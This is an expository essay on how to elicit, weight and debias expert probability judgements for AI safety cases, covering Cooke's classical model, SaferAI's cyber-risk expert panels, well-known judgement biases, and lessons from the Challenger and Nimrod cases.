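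One mathematical argument for averaging log-odds is that if all five experts learn a new fact that doubles each one's odds, the combined odds double too, as they would for a single person who followed Bayes' rule. The mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property. But when every expert gives a claim a probability above 0.5, the mean leaves at least as much doubt as the log-odds average. This makes the mean the more cautious choice for a safety claim, and it also gives a lone sceptic more influence over the result.

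None of the three rules counts agreement as extra evidence. All five experts have read the same drill report, so if that report is misleading, it has misled all of them. An assessor who started at even odds and wrongly treated the experts as independent would multiply their odds together, get about 100,000 to 1, and conclude that the claim was practically certain.

When experts give ranges, the analyst must also decide what to average. Suppose one expert expects the shutdown to take 2 to 6 hours and another expects 40 to 60. Averaging the ends gives 21 to 33 hours, which neither expert believes. Averaging the two probability distributions keeps both possibilities. Hemming and colleagues still average the ends because everyone can follow the calculation, but they acknowledge that this performed poorly compared with averaging fitted distributions in tests on data from 73 expert studies.

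### Cooke's classical model

All of these rules give every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, argued that an expert's weight should depend on performance. His classical model (1991) tests experts on seed questions, which are questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the approach as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis.

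For every seed question an expert gives three numbers, which are the 5%, 50% and 95% points of her probability distribution. They divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she is well calibrated, the truth should fall in those intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the calculation. Let p₁ to p₄ be those expected shares, s₁ to s₄ the shares that actually occurred, and N the number of seed questions. The distance between the two sets of shares is

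I(s, p) = Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

and the calibration score is

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N × I(s, p)),

where χ² has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. In words, C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The table shows invented results for four experts who each answered 20 seed questions.

| Truths in each of the four intervals | Truths outside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
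|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.006 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest span that covers the truth and every expert's numbers, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of that span taken up by the expert's interval k, her information on that question is

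Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ),

and her score is the average over all the seed questions. On a span of 0 to 100 hours, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread her belief evenly and scores 0. One who answers 10, 20 and 40 scores about 0.88.

The combined distribution is a weighted mean of the experts' distributions. Each expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score when it is treated as one more expert.

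Calibration usually affects the product more than information does. Even if the fourth expert in the table had an information score of 3 and the first expert had a score of 1, the fourth would get less than 2% of the first's weight. People who are confidently wrong therefore have almost no influence, which is the model's main attraction for safety work.

Cooke's model works with quantities, so the removal claim has to be rephrased as a question about hours. Suppose an expert's three numbers are 4, 12 and 36 hours. The model spreads the 45% probability evenly between 12 and 36 hours, so half of it falls before the 24-hour deadline. Her probability for the removal claim is 50% plus 22.5%, or 72.5%.

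### The dispute over performance weights

The case for testing experts is strong. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, looked at 33 applications of the model between 2006 and March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. Overall, combinations that weighted experts by performance were more accurate and more informative than those that weighted them equally.

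Critics question how much of this advantage is real. In an earlier comparison of 45 studies, Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens found that performance weights beat equal weights in 44, and beat both equal weights and the single best expert in 27. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) gives two reasons for caution. Cooke and Goossens judged the methods by calibration times information, the same formula that sets Cooke's weights. They also tested the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, which could favour performance weights.

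The usual remedy is cross-validation, in which researchers set the weights on some of the seed questions and test them on the others. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, discusses several such attempts that other researchers made after he and Goossens published their data in 2008. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) reports a later test on the same 45 studies that avoids both problems by leaving out one seed question at a time and using a logarithmic score in place of Cooke's formula. It tested a new way of combining experts, which had a 99.9% probability of being better than equal weights on average but only a 66% probability of being better than Cooke's. This doesn't compare Cooke's weights with equal weights directly, but it does suggest that equal weights leave room for improvement and that Cooke's method captures a good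 part of it.

Results from other fields are less encouraging. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites three studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) describes the simple average of economists' inflation forecasts as "difficult to outperform in practice". In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which covers forecasts of cases and deaths in the United States, performance weights improved the combined predictions of deaths from computer models but not those from human forecasters. With other ways of filling in missing forecasts, the weights sometimes improved the human predictions too.

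Calleo notes that critics have found the weights sensitive to the choice of seed questions. The critics also point out that the calibration score isn't a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, experts can expect to maximise their score only by stating what they really believe.

Calleo adds a problem that the earlier critics missed. The formula assumes that the seed questions are independent, but their answers often share a cause. Suppose ten questions ask how long shutdown drills took in a year when the company's cloud provider was unusually slow. All ten true values come out high, and a well-calibrated expert looks incompetent because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. He estimates that in three real social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much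 information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

Cooke's method is also "fairly demanding", as Hanea and Nane put it in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. On this evidence, seed questions are worth the effort mainly for finding experts whose ranges are much too narrow. Fine distinctions between the remaining experts depend on a few questions and may not hold with a different set.

### Two expert panels on AI and cybercrime

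The research organisation SaferAI has twice asked human experts how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks, each time using a version of IDEA. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports the pilot, in which experts estimated how much a language model would help a criminal group create and deploy malware against a large company. Murray and colleagues chose five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve each of the five. For each task, the experts imagined a model that could solve it but nothing harder, and estimated the group's chance of success with that model. Murray and colleagues told them that the chance without a model was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study.

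The team invited 20 specialists. Eleven accepted, nine took part, and two of those had to leave after the first hour. The experts worked in two groups, and for each puzzle they had only seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise. The team discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. As a result, the published estimates for the three hardest puzzles come from only five experts.

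From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second range is wide because the two groups of experts disagreed. For the hardest of the five puzzles, three experts in one group gave 70%, 70% and 75%, and two in the other both gave 38%.

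The first group thought that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a great deal. The second thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, so a model's ability to solve puzzles is weak evidence of whether a gang would succeed. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard the puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The two groups never had the chance to debate with each other whether solving puzzles shows that a model would be useful in a real attack.

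The pooled estimate for these five answers depends heavily on the pooling rule. The mean is about 58% and the log-odds average is about 59%. No expert's answer was within ten percentage points of either. The median is 70%, but only because three of the five experts happened to be in the first group. With two from the first group and three from the second, it would probably have been about 38%. A reader who saw only one of these numbers would miss the most useful finding, that the experts disagreed about what the benchmark measures.

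The wording of the question also caused problems. Experts asked how well defended the target was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. On the easiest puzzle, one expert lowered their estimate from 75% to 30% after five minutes of discussion. Murray and colleagues concluded that future studies should describe the scenario in more detail and give people longer to study it.

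The second study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), did both. Murray, Quarks and colleagues built nine models of different kinds of attack and asked human experts about one of them, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. These nine answered in their own time, met online for a discussion led by experienced forecasters, and then answered again.

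The ransomware model has ten uncertain factors, such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage per attack. Experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI capability, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert in each round, each with an uncertainty range and a reason. To save effort, the team didn't ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. Even so, Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months, so they also experimented with language models as simulated experts.

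They used the four-part question throughout, even for probabilities, although Hemming and colleagues would normally use three parts for the probability of a single event. The choice is defensible for a step's success rate over many attacks, because that rate is a proportion and an expert can sensibly be unsure of it. The removal claim is different because it concerns one company and perhaps one emergency.

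To combine the answers, the team fitted a probability distribution to each estimate and drew many random samples. For each sample, they picked one expert at random and used that expert's distributions for every factor. The nine experts therefore had equal weight, and one who was pessimistic about every factor stayed pessimistic throughout a sample. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they want ranges rather than single numbers because so much about AI's effects is uncertain.

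The experts varied widely in how they used those ranges. Murray and colleagues calculated a correlation for each expert to see whether they gave wider ranges when their best estimates were further from everyone else's. It ran from 0.08, practically no relationship, to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. The experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, though probabilities have less room to vary because they can't exceed 1.

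Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They point out that all nine experts could be wrong together, so agreeing with the group doesn't show that an expert is accurate. Neither study reports any seed questions, so we can't tell whether the pilot group that answered 70% or the one that answered 38% deserves more trust.

### Seed questions for claims that seldom resolve

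Cooke's model needs questions with known answers, and safety claims rarely come with any. For example, the emergency in the removal claim never happens if all goes well. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as one obstacle to using Bayesian networks for AI risk. Hemming and colleagues think carefully written test questions are the best check available when nobody can verify the judgements themselves.

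Such questions can come from past data. Soares and colleagues describe a study in which experts forecast how often various bacteria would resist various antibiotics. The researchers used ten seed questions about the same resistance rates in earlier periods, for which they already had data. An AI developer could similarly use its own records to ask outside experts how many hours the company took to withdraw a faulty model update last year, or how long an earlier misuse campaign ran before monitoring detected it. Experts who already know the answers would have to skip those questions.

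Experts can also be tested on events that are about to happen. Before an unannounced shutdown drill, each expert could state the 5%, 50% and 95% points for how long it will take. They could do the same for a new model's score on a dangerous-capability test that the developer hasn't run yet, or for the number of serious incidents the monitoring team will log next quarter. Some risk estimates eventually become testable too. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show no change, its builders know something in it needs revising.

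Records from other companies would help show what executives do when a shutdown costs money, which drills can't. Airlines have grounded aircraft, carmakers have recalled cars, and software firms have switched off profitable products. An analyst could pick cases that the experts are unlikely to know in detail and ask them how many days passed between the first confirmed warning and the withdrawal. These cases aren't about AI, so an expert who does well on them may still misjudge an AI company. A seed question about a drill is closer to the subject but concerns a much easier decision. A sensible set would contain both kinds, and mixing companies and years would also reduce the dependence that Calleo warns about.

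Even a good set of seed questions can't confirm very high confidence. Suppose an expert says 0.99 on each of 20 independent yes-or-no seed questions and gets them all right. If she really is right 99% of the time, she has about an 82% chance of doing this. If she is right only 95% of the time, her error rate is five times what she claims, but she still has about a 36% chance of a perfect score. Twenty questions will usually expose someone who claims 0.99 and is right only 80% of the time, since that person would get a perfect score about once in 87 attempts. But twenty are too few to reliably distinguish 0.99 from 0.95, and on a critical leaf claim that difference may decide whether the system is safe enough to deploy.

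## Biases in expert probabilities and what reduces them

A single safety case yields too few checkable answers to show whether to believe an expert's probability of 0.99. Psychologists have spent decades collecting probabilities on questions with known answers, and have found that people's errors tend to run in the same direction. Averaging a panel's probabilities reduces random errors but doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share. Most of these biases raise confidence in a safety claim, though a few can lower it, depending on the question's wording.

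### Overconfidence

Overconfidence here means being more certain of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early experiments in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found overconfidence in most tasks. When people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing an unknown quantity, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside, instead of the expected 2%.

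The largest test on professionals is Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, which surveyed 1,894 military and civilian security officials at four defence colleges. Each official estimated how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, for instance that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements that officials rated 90% likely, 57% were true. The table compares their results with those of volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, and of workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The volunteers answered different questions, so only the first and last rows are roughly comparable.

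| Group | True when rated 80% likely | True when rated 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Security officials | 55% | 62% |
| Good Judgment Project | 75% | 85% |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 55% | 55% |

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.250. The officials scored 0.280 on average, and 68% of them did worse than 0.250.

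That doesn't mean they knew nothing. Lichtenstein and colleagues set out a way of splitting the score, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that separates knowledge from calibration. Group a person's answers by the probability given. For each group t, let n be the number of answers, r the stated probability and c the share that turned out true. Let N be the total number of answers and C the share of all the statements that were true. Then

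Brier score = C(1 − C) + Σ (n/N)(r − c)² − Σ (n/N)(c − C)².

The first term depends only on the questions. The second is the penalty for bad calibration, and the third is the credit for telling more likely statements from less likely ones. Friedman's officials earned some of that credit, because the statements they rated higher were more often true, but the calibration penalty cancelled it. On the statements they rated at 90%, the penalty was (0.90 − 0.57)², or about 0.11, which is large given that someone who knows nothing and always answers 50% scores 0.25.

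A serious objection to experiments like this is that the choice of questions can make people look overconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that an experimenter who uses only a few questions may pick too many deceptive ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. In a German experiment published in 1991, participants averaged 67% confidence on the usual kind of general-knowledge questions and got 53% right. When the same people compared the populations of randomly drawn cities, they averaged 71% confidence and got 72% right. Friedman used more than 250 questions, which reduces this risk, but he didn't draw them at random from the problems that officials face.

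Friedman also says that his survey measures quick intuition, and considered judgements can err in the other direction. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which Friedman reports were underconfident. An expert on a well-run panel has weeks to think, so her position is closer to the Canadian analysts' than to that of an official filling in a survey. But those analysts forecast the Middle East professionally, and nobody does that for AI shutdowns. It would be a mistake to apply Friedman's 57% to a leaf claim or to assume that deliberation eliminates overconfidence.

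Expertise alone doesn't remove overconfidence either. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked information-technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, to estimate ranges for quantities about both the IT industry and the university. Each group was expert in one subject and new to the other. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, and these effects roughly cancelled, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. A panel of specialists will therefore probably give better central estimates of how long a shutdown takes, but too many shutdowns will still take longer than the panel's ranges allow.

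Friedman also found that the officials made larger errors when they called a statement likely than when they called it unlikely. Statements rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, an error of 22 percentage points, compared with 33 points at the other end of the scale. The officials were especially prone to believe false statements. Safety claims are nearly always phrased so that "true" means "safe", so this tendency would inflate confidence in them. To check for it, an assessor could put the removal claim to half the panel and its negation to the other half, and see whether the two sets of answers are consistent. Friedman also had some officials answer in words such as "likely" and "almost certain", which made no meaningful difference, so practitioners who avoid numbers because experts are overconfident will get the same overconfidence in words.

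Asking experts for each end of a range separately can reduce overconfidence. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman asked some people for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the truth. They asked others first for a number with a 90% chance of being below the truth, then for one with a 90% chance of being above it. The two requests are logically equivalent, but the ranges given in one step contained the truth 39% of the time and those given in two steps 57%. Thinking about each end separately seems to make people look for reasons why the answer might be low and then for reasons why it might be high.

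In a dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into intervals and asked people for the probability of each one. This reduced the bias and sometimes eliminated it. For the removal claim, an expert would spread 100% over "under 6 hours", "6 to 12 hours" and so on up to "more than a week". The expert can't overlook the slow outcomes, because each interval needs a probability. Soll, Palley and colleagues argue in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that people need this sort of help because they are aware that they lack knowledge but don't know how to build that awareness into the probabilities they state.

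### Probabilities near 0 and 1

Safety cases need probabilities near 100%, where people's stated confidence is least reliable. Barrett and colleagues, for example, calculate that each of the seven judgements in their fragment would need about 99.3% confidence for the whole fragment to reach 95%.

In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein examined only the answers that people said they were absolutely sure of. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, those answers were right 70% to 85% of the time. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) put the error rate for answers people were certain of at about 20%. The 1977 team thought participants might have misunderstood percentages, so they ran a second experiment using odds. Participants saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, and gave the odds that they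 had correctly picked the more common one. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right about three-quarters of the time instead of the 99% that those odds imply.

Those tests asked people with no particular expertise about general knowledge, and a careful engineer would surely do better. But she could still be badly wrong, because lowering a probability from 0.99 to 0.95 raises the chance of being wrong fivefold, from 1% to 5%. A drop of the same size from 0.70 to 0.66 would hardly matter.

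Weather forecasters are the encouraging exception. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe them as quite well calibrated, and note that they had used probabilities in daily forecasts for years. Forecasters predict the same sort of event repeatedly and find out the next day whether they were right. An expert on emergency shutdowns of AI systems may never see one, and so may never get this kind of feedback.

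Training can replace some of that experience. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 assessments each, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants improved considerably, with nearly all of the improvement coming after the first round of feedback, and a second experiment with only three sessions gave the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so practice questions about stock prices may do little to prepare experts to judge a safety case. About a third of the participants used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training, so screening experts may do as much good as teaching them.

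In one part of Friedman's study, a random half of the officials read a two-minute note saying that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all would have scored better with less certainty. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). Any panel could use such a note. However, 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. Nearly all of the gain came from people moving their answers closer to 50%, from an average of 28 percentage points away to 23. An expert who has learned to give less extreme answers knows that her 0.99 is probably too high, but not whether it should be 0.97 or 0.80.

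An analyst could correct an expert's probabilities by fitting a line through past probabilities and outcomes to estimate how often events given 0.99 happen. This requires a long record on similar questions, which seldom exists for a leaf claim. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, raise a more theoretical difficulty, which is that an assessor who gets no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the events as independent. The leaf claims of one safety case aren't independent, because they concern the same company and often the same staff. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

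Asking experts for reasons they might be wrong is the technique that best fits safety cases. Koriat and colleagues had people write down reasons before stating their confidence. Reasons for the chosen answer made no difference, but reasons against it modestly improved calibration. Assurance 2.0 already requires a search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) before anyone assigns a probability, which amounts to the same exercise on a larger scale. Nobody has shown that this technique, or any question format, makes a stated probability of 0.99 reliable.

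An assessor can at least ask what would justify the figure. Suppose an expert initially thinks companies could meet a 24-hour deadline at any rate from 0 to 1, with every rate equally likely. She then learns that the company met the deadline in all n comparable emergencies. Her probability that it will do so in the next one should be (n + 1)/(n + 2). She needs 98 such emergencies to reach 0.99 and 141 to reach 0.993. She may have other good reasons for confidence, such as an automatic cut-off that no executive can override. These belong in the argument, where reviewers can challenge them.

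### Anchors, pass marks and memorable cases

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

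Professionals' estimates also shift toward numbers that look relevant. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house and value it. They gave all the agents the same information except for the asking price, which was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. The average valuations were about $67,800 and $75,200, a gap 41% as large as the gap in asking prices. Few of the agents mentioned the asking price as a factor.

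Giving experts an arbitrary figure to adjust, which the one supporter of numbers among the 19 practitioners had found helpful, closely resembles the wheel-of-fortune experiment. It may well make experts more comfortable, but it pulls their estimates towards the facilitator's number. A low starting figure would reduce confidence in the claim, and a high one would raise it. If the figure isn't itself evidence, facilitators can avoid this bias by withholding it until experts have made their first estimates, as Hemming and colleagues advise. When experts must see the figure, asking them to list reasons why it might be wrong has reduced anchoring in experiments, including one in which German car dealers and mechanics valued a used car.

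If the panel knows that the developer will accept the removal claim at 0.90, its members may anchor on that number. Anchoring would pull a doubter up from 0.60 and a confident expert down from 0.99. Anyone who wants the system released would also have a reason to raise 0.88 to 0.90 but none to lower 0.92. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which involved safety assessors or pass marks. A developer could easily test it by telling only half the panel the threshold. Meanwhile, the developer can simply fix the threshold in advance and keep it from the experts until they have given their second answers. That won't work when the threshold comes from a published standard, but asking for hours instead of a probability would then make the pass mark harder to aim at.

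Availability bias arises when people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman read people lists of names, some with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men and others the reverse. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In a safety case, the effect depends on what the experts remember. An engineer who took part in three smooth drills will find compliance easier to imagine than a colleague who once saw a manager overrule an alarm. After a notorious incident, a whole panel may become too pessimistic about that type of failure and neglect the others. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) warns that faulty perceptions of hazards are likely to misdirect efforts at protection. Records of comparable cases can correct this bias if someone collects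 them by a rule instead of asking the panel what they recall.

### Failures left off the list

A related experiment raises a concern about fault trees, which are diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full version had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged under each branch. Other participants saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems".

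The people who saw the full tree gave those three causes and "all other problems" a combined 47%. The people who saw the pruned tree should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. They assigned most of the missing probability to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics did only a little better, giving 22% where the full tree implied 44%. Telling people to think about what the tree had left out helped only partly.

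Experts' tendency to underestimate failures missing from a fault tree raises their confidence in a safety claim, and a tidy diagram probably makes this bias worse. An expert assessing the claim that a model can be removed may think of executives who refuse and engineers who don't answer the phone. If the tree omits a business partner that runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the expert will probably underestimate that risk. A second team could list failures before seeing the first team's diagram, since the finished diagram shows only the failures the first team included.

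Listing more failures can itself raise the estimated probability of failure, because people give an event more probability when its parts are described. In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. Students who estimated the probability of "natural causes" as a whole gave 58% on average, while those who estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the experimenters split them into accident, homicide and other.

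The true figures were about 92% for natural causes and 8% for unnatural ones, so splitting improved the first estimate and made the second much worse. Splitting isn't a remedy in itself, and it gives whoever writes the question a lot of influence over the answer. A developer who asks separately about four ways the shutdown could succeed will get a higher total than one who asks about success in general. A critic can raise the total for failure in the same way. The fairest approach is to break down both sides to a similar level of detail and check whether an expert's probabilities for success and failure add up to 1. If they add up to 1.2, she has to decide which ones to lower.

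Breaking up a claim helps because people are poor at judging the chance that several things will all go right. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, which Tversky and Kahneman describe, people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red to betting on drawing one once from a bag that was half red, even though the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. An expert who judges the seven-day claim as a whole is prone to the same error, since it too depends on seven things that each look likely. If she judges them one by one, she can calculate their combined probability instead of relying on intuition.

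### Group pressure

Solomon Asch ran the classic experiments on conformity in the 1950s. A participant sat with a group of actors and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People working alone almost never got it wrong, but when the actors all gave the same wrong answer, participants went along with them about 37% of the time. The figure fell sharply if participants could write their answers down, or if a single actor gave the right one.

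A probability for a leaf claim is much harder to judge than the length of a line, so an expert has more reason to defer to others, and deferring is sometimes sensible. But a panel can converge without learning anything. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts such as Swiss crime figures, answering each question five times. Students who saw the others' estimates between rounds moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's answer didn't become more accurate. These students saw only numbers, whereas the members of the starfish panel also heard each other's reasons, and their average did improve. When experts exchange reasons and then give a second answer privately, they keep most of the benefit of discussion and face less pressure to conform.

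Discussion doesn't remove the biases everyone brings to it. Friedman cites work by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which individual biases persisted in groups, and other research in which group members adopted more extreme views. Bloomfield and Rushby say they would prefer assessors to reach their confidence figures by consensus, using rational methods. A panel that does this should also record each member's private first answer. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether members were persuaded by good arguments or deferred to a senior colleague who spoke first.

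### Teams that judge their own system

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one wants. Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated it in 1992 with a fake medical test that people gave themselves with a strip of paper. People who got bad news were much more likely to repeat the test. A developer who reruns a failed shutdown drill until it succeeds, but never reruns a successful one, is doing the same thing, even if each rerun has a reasonable excuse.

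The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000 per flight. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. Feynman pointed out that at one in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. The programme lost two in 135 flights, or one in about 68.

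NASA's managers and engineers gave probabilities of losing the space shuttle that differed by a factor of a thousand. Feynman couldn't tell whether the managers believed their figures or wanted to reassure those who funded the programme. Bloomfield and Rushby attributed the managers' error to figures that understated how much was unknown and ignored the probability of catastrophic failure. Whatever their motives, the managers who gave the optimistic figures had a launch schedule to keep. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against flying in such cold weather. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its advice.

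The Nimrod Review, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, examined an actual safety case. A Royal Air Force Nimrod had caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up the aircraft's safety case in the preceding years, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". A competent one would probably have caught the design flaws behind the fire, some of which were decades old. But almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete, about 40% of the hazards were still open and a further 30% were unclassified.

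In the terms used for leaf claims, the team's prior was so high that the evidence could hardly change its conclusion. That could happen without anyone being dishonest about the probability of a fire, although Haddon-Cave was scathing about how the company presented its unfinished work. A parallel in AI is a model that has been on sale for a year without a known disaster. That record is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence about rare failures and weaker still about the next model.

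### Challengers and outside reviewers

Barrett and colleagues propose appointing internal and outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws, and argue that this goal makes them well placed to counter such biases. The proposal is sensible, but they don't test it, and the evidence from other fields is mixed.

An appointed role changes people's judgements. In a 2013 study, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, telling each, at random, that they were working for the prosecution or the defence. Those on the prosecution's side gave higher risk scores on average. The gap was smaller on the more structured scale, which left less to judgement. If a nominal employer can sway trained professionals like this, a developer's own assessors will be biased towards release, and a challenger whose job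 is to find fault will be biased against it.

The two biases don't necessarily cancel. Suppose the developer's team gives the removal claim 0.98, the challengers give it 0.70, and the average is 0.84. If the evidence warranted 0.95, the developer was closer than the average. If it warranted 0.50, both sides were too high, perhaps because neither had thought of the partner's servers. The biases cancel only if the errors are about equal in size and opposite in direction, and nobody can check that without already knowing the right figure. Both sides will also share some errors, since they have read the same drill report and probably trained in the same discipline.

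The challengers' reasons are much more useful than their probabilities, because the developer has to answer a sound defeater even if the challenger who found it was biased. This is the better argument for the proposal, and it doesn't assume that biases cancel.

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing someone who really disagreed with groups in which someone was assigned to play devil's advocate. The real dissenter prompted more original thinking, while the devil's advocate tended to make people think of more support for what they already believed, possibly because everybody knew she didn't mean what she said. A developer would therefore do better to find reviewers who already doubt the safety case than to assign a loyal colleague to argue against it.

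Outside reviewers also need time, access and a willingness to refuse approval. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, but Haddon-Cave found that its representative agreed to sign off BAE Systems' work without having read any of the reports.

### Forecasts of AI capabilities

An inability argument depends heavily on whether AI experts tend to overestimate or underestimate progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists, and "superforecasters" with excellent records on other subjects, to forecast results on several AI benchmarks. In 2025 it reported that the specialists had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The specialists had put the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and the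 superforecasters had put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

In another 2025 study, which is more relevant to safety cases, the institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but it happened within months, when the test's developers tried OpenAI's o3 model that spring. A panel that relied on these forecasts would have been far too confident that a model lacked the ability.

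The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. These misses don't amount to many independent errors, because a single surprise, that models improved faster than people expected, could account for most of them. Calleo's ten slow shutdown drills count as less than ten for the same reason. A benchmark score also differs from an ability to do harm, as half of the SaferAI pilot group insisted. But the error is in the dangerous direction, because underestimating a model's abilities makes an inability claim look safer than it is.

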